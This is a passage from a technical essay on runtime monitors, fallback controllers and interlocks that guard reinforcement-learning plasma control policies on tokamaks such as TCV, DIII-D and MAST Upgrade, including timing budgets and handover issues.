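|---|---|---|
| TCV, elongation 1.9 | 0.5 ms | 5 |
| TCV, main demonstration | 4.6 ms | 46 |
| Simulated MAST Upgrade task in *Praxist* | About 1.5 ms | 3 |

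Detection, switching and the power supplies' delay must all fit into this time. These figures are only a guide, because real coils take time to respond, which slows both the wrong push and the correction. If a verifier could prove that the network never pushes the wrong way with more than half the available strength, the time available at elongation 1.9 would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 ms.

The monitor can't wait for a full reconstruction of the plasma either. According to Felici's slides, modern codes routinely take less than 1 ms, but a displacement growing at 1,400 per second becomes four times larger in 1 ms. A weighted sum of a few magnetic signals, like the one in DIII-D's vertical loop, would be faster. An engineer could base the trigger on *TubeDAgger* (2025), which uses GoTube to enclose the states an expert policy visits in a tube and so limit how often the expert has to intervene. On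 TCV, the monitor could act when the plasma left a tube around normal operation, but this tube would have only a statistical guarantee.

The fallback might also have to take over in difficult conditions. On TCV, the conventional controller handed over to the learned policy at low elongation, but a rescue would return control to the conventional controller, possibly at high elongation. The learned policy also drives the plasma current with varying combinations of ohmic and poloidal field coils, whereas conventional controllers usually keep the coils' roles separate. The conventional controller could therefore take over with coil currents it would never have produced, and R has to include them.

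An interlock that ends the discharge is simpler for limits such as coil current. It must trip below the true limit by at least the amount the current can rise before the supply shuts off. This protects the coil but may lose the plasma. A false alarm can also cause a disruption, as one did in TCV discharge 87970.

### Protection on today's machines

Galperti and colleagues report that TCV's control system includes real-time plasma supervision, an event monitor and disruption-avoidance schemes. The 2022 paper does not describe an automatic switch from the learned policy back to the conventional controller, and its advice about fallbacks is for other tokamaks that might adopt the method.

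Some machines, including DIII-D, keep vertical stabilisation separate from shape control. The strongest baseline in *Praxist*, modelled on MAST Upgrade's control system, also has an independent vertical loop, which corrects the plasma in proportion to its displacement and speed. This lets a small and nearly linear controller handle the fast instability, and gives a monitor more time to catch mistakes by a network that only adjusts the shape. The 2022 policy controlled all 19 coils, including the pair inside the vessel meant for vertical control, so adding a separate vertical controller would change the closed loop it was trained for.
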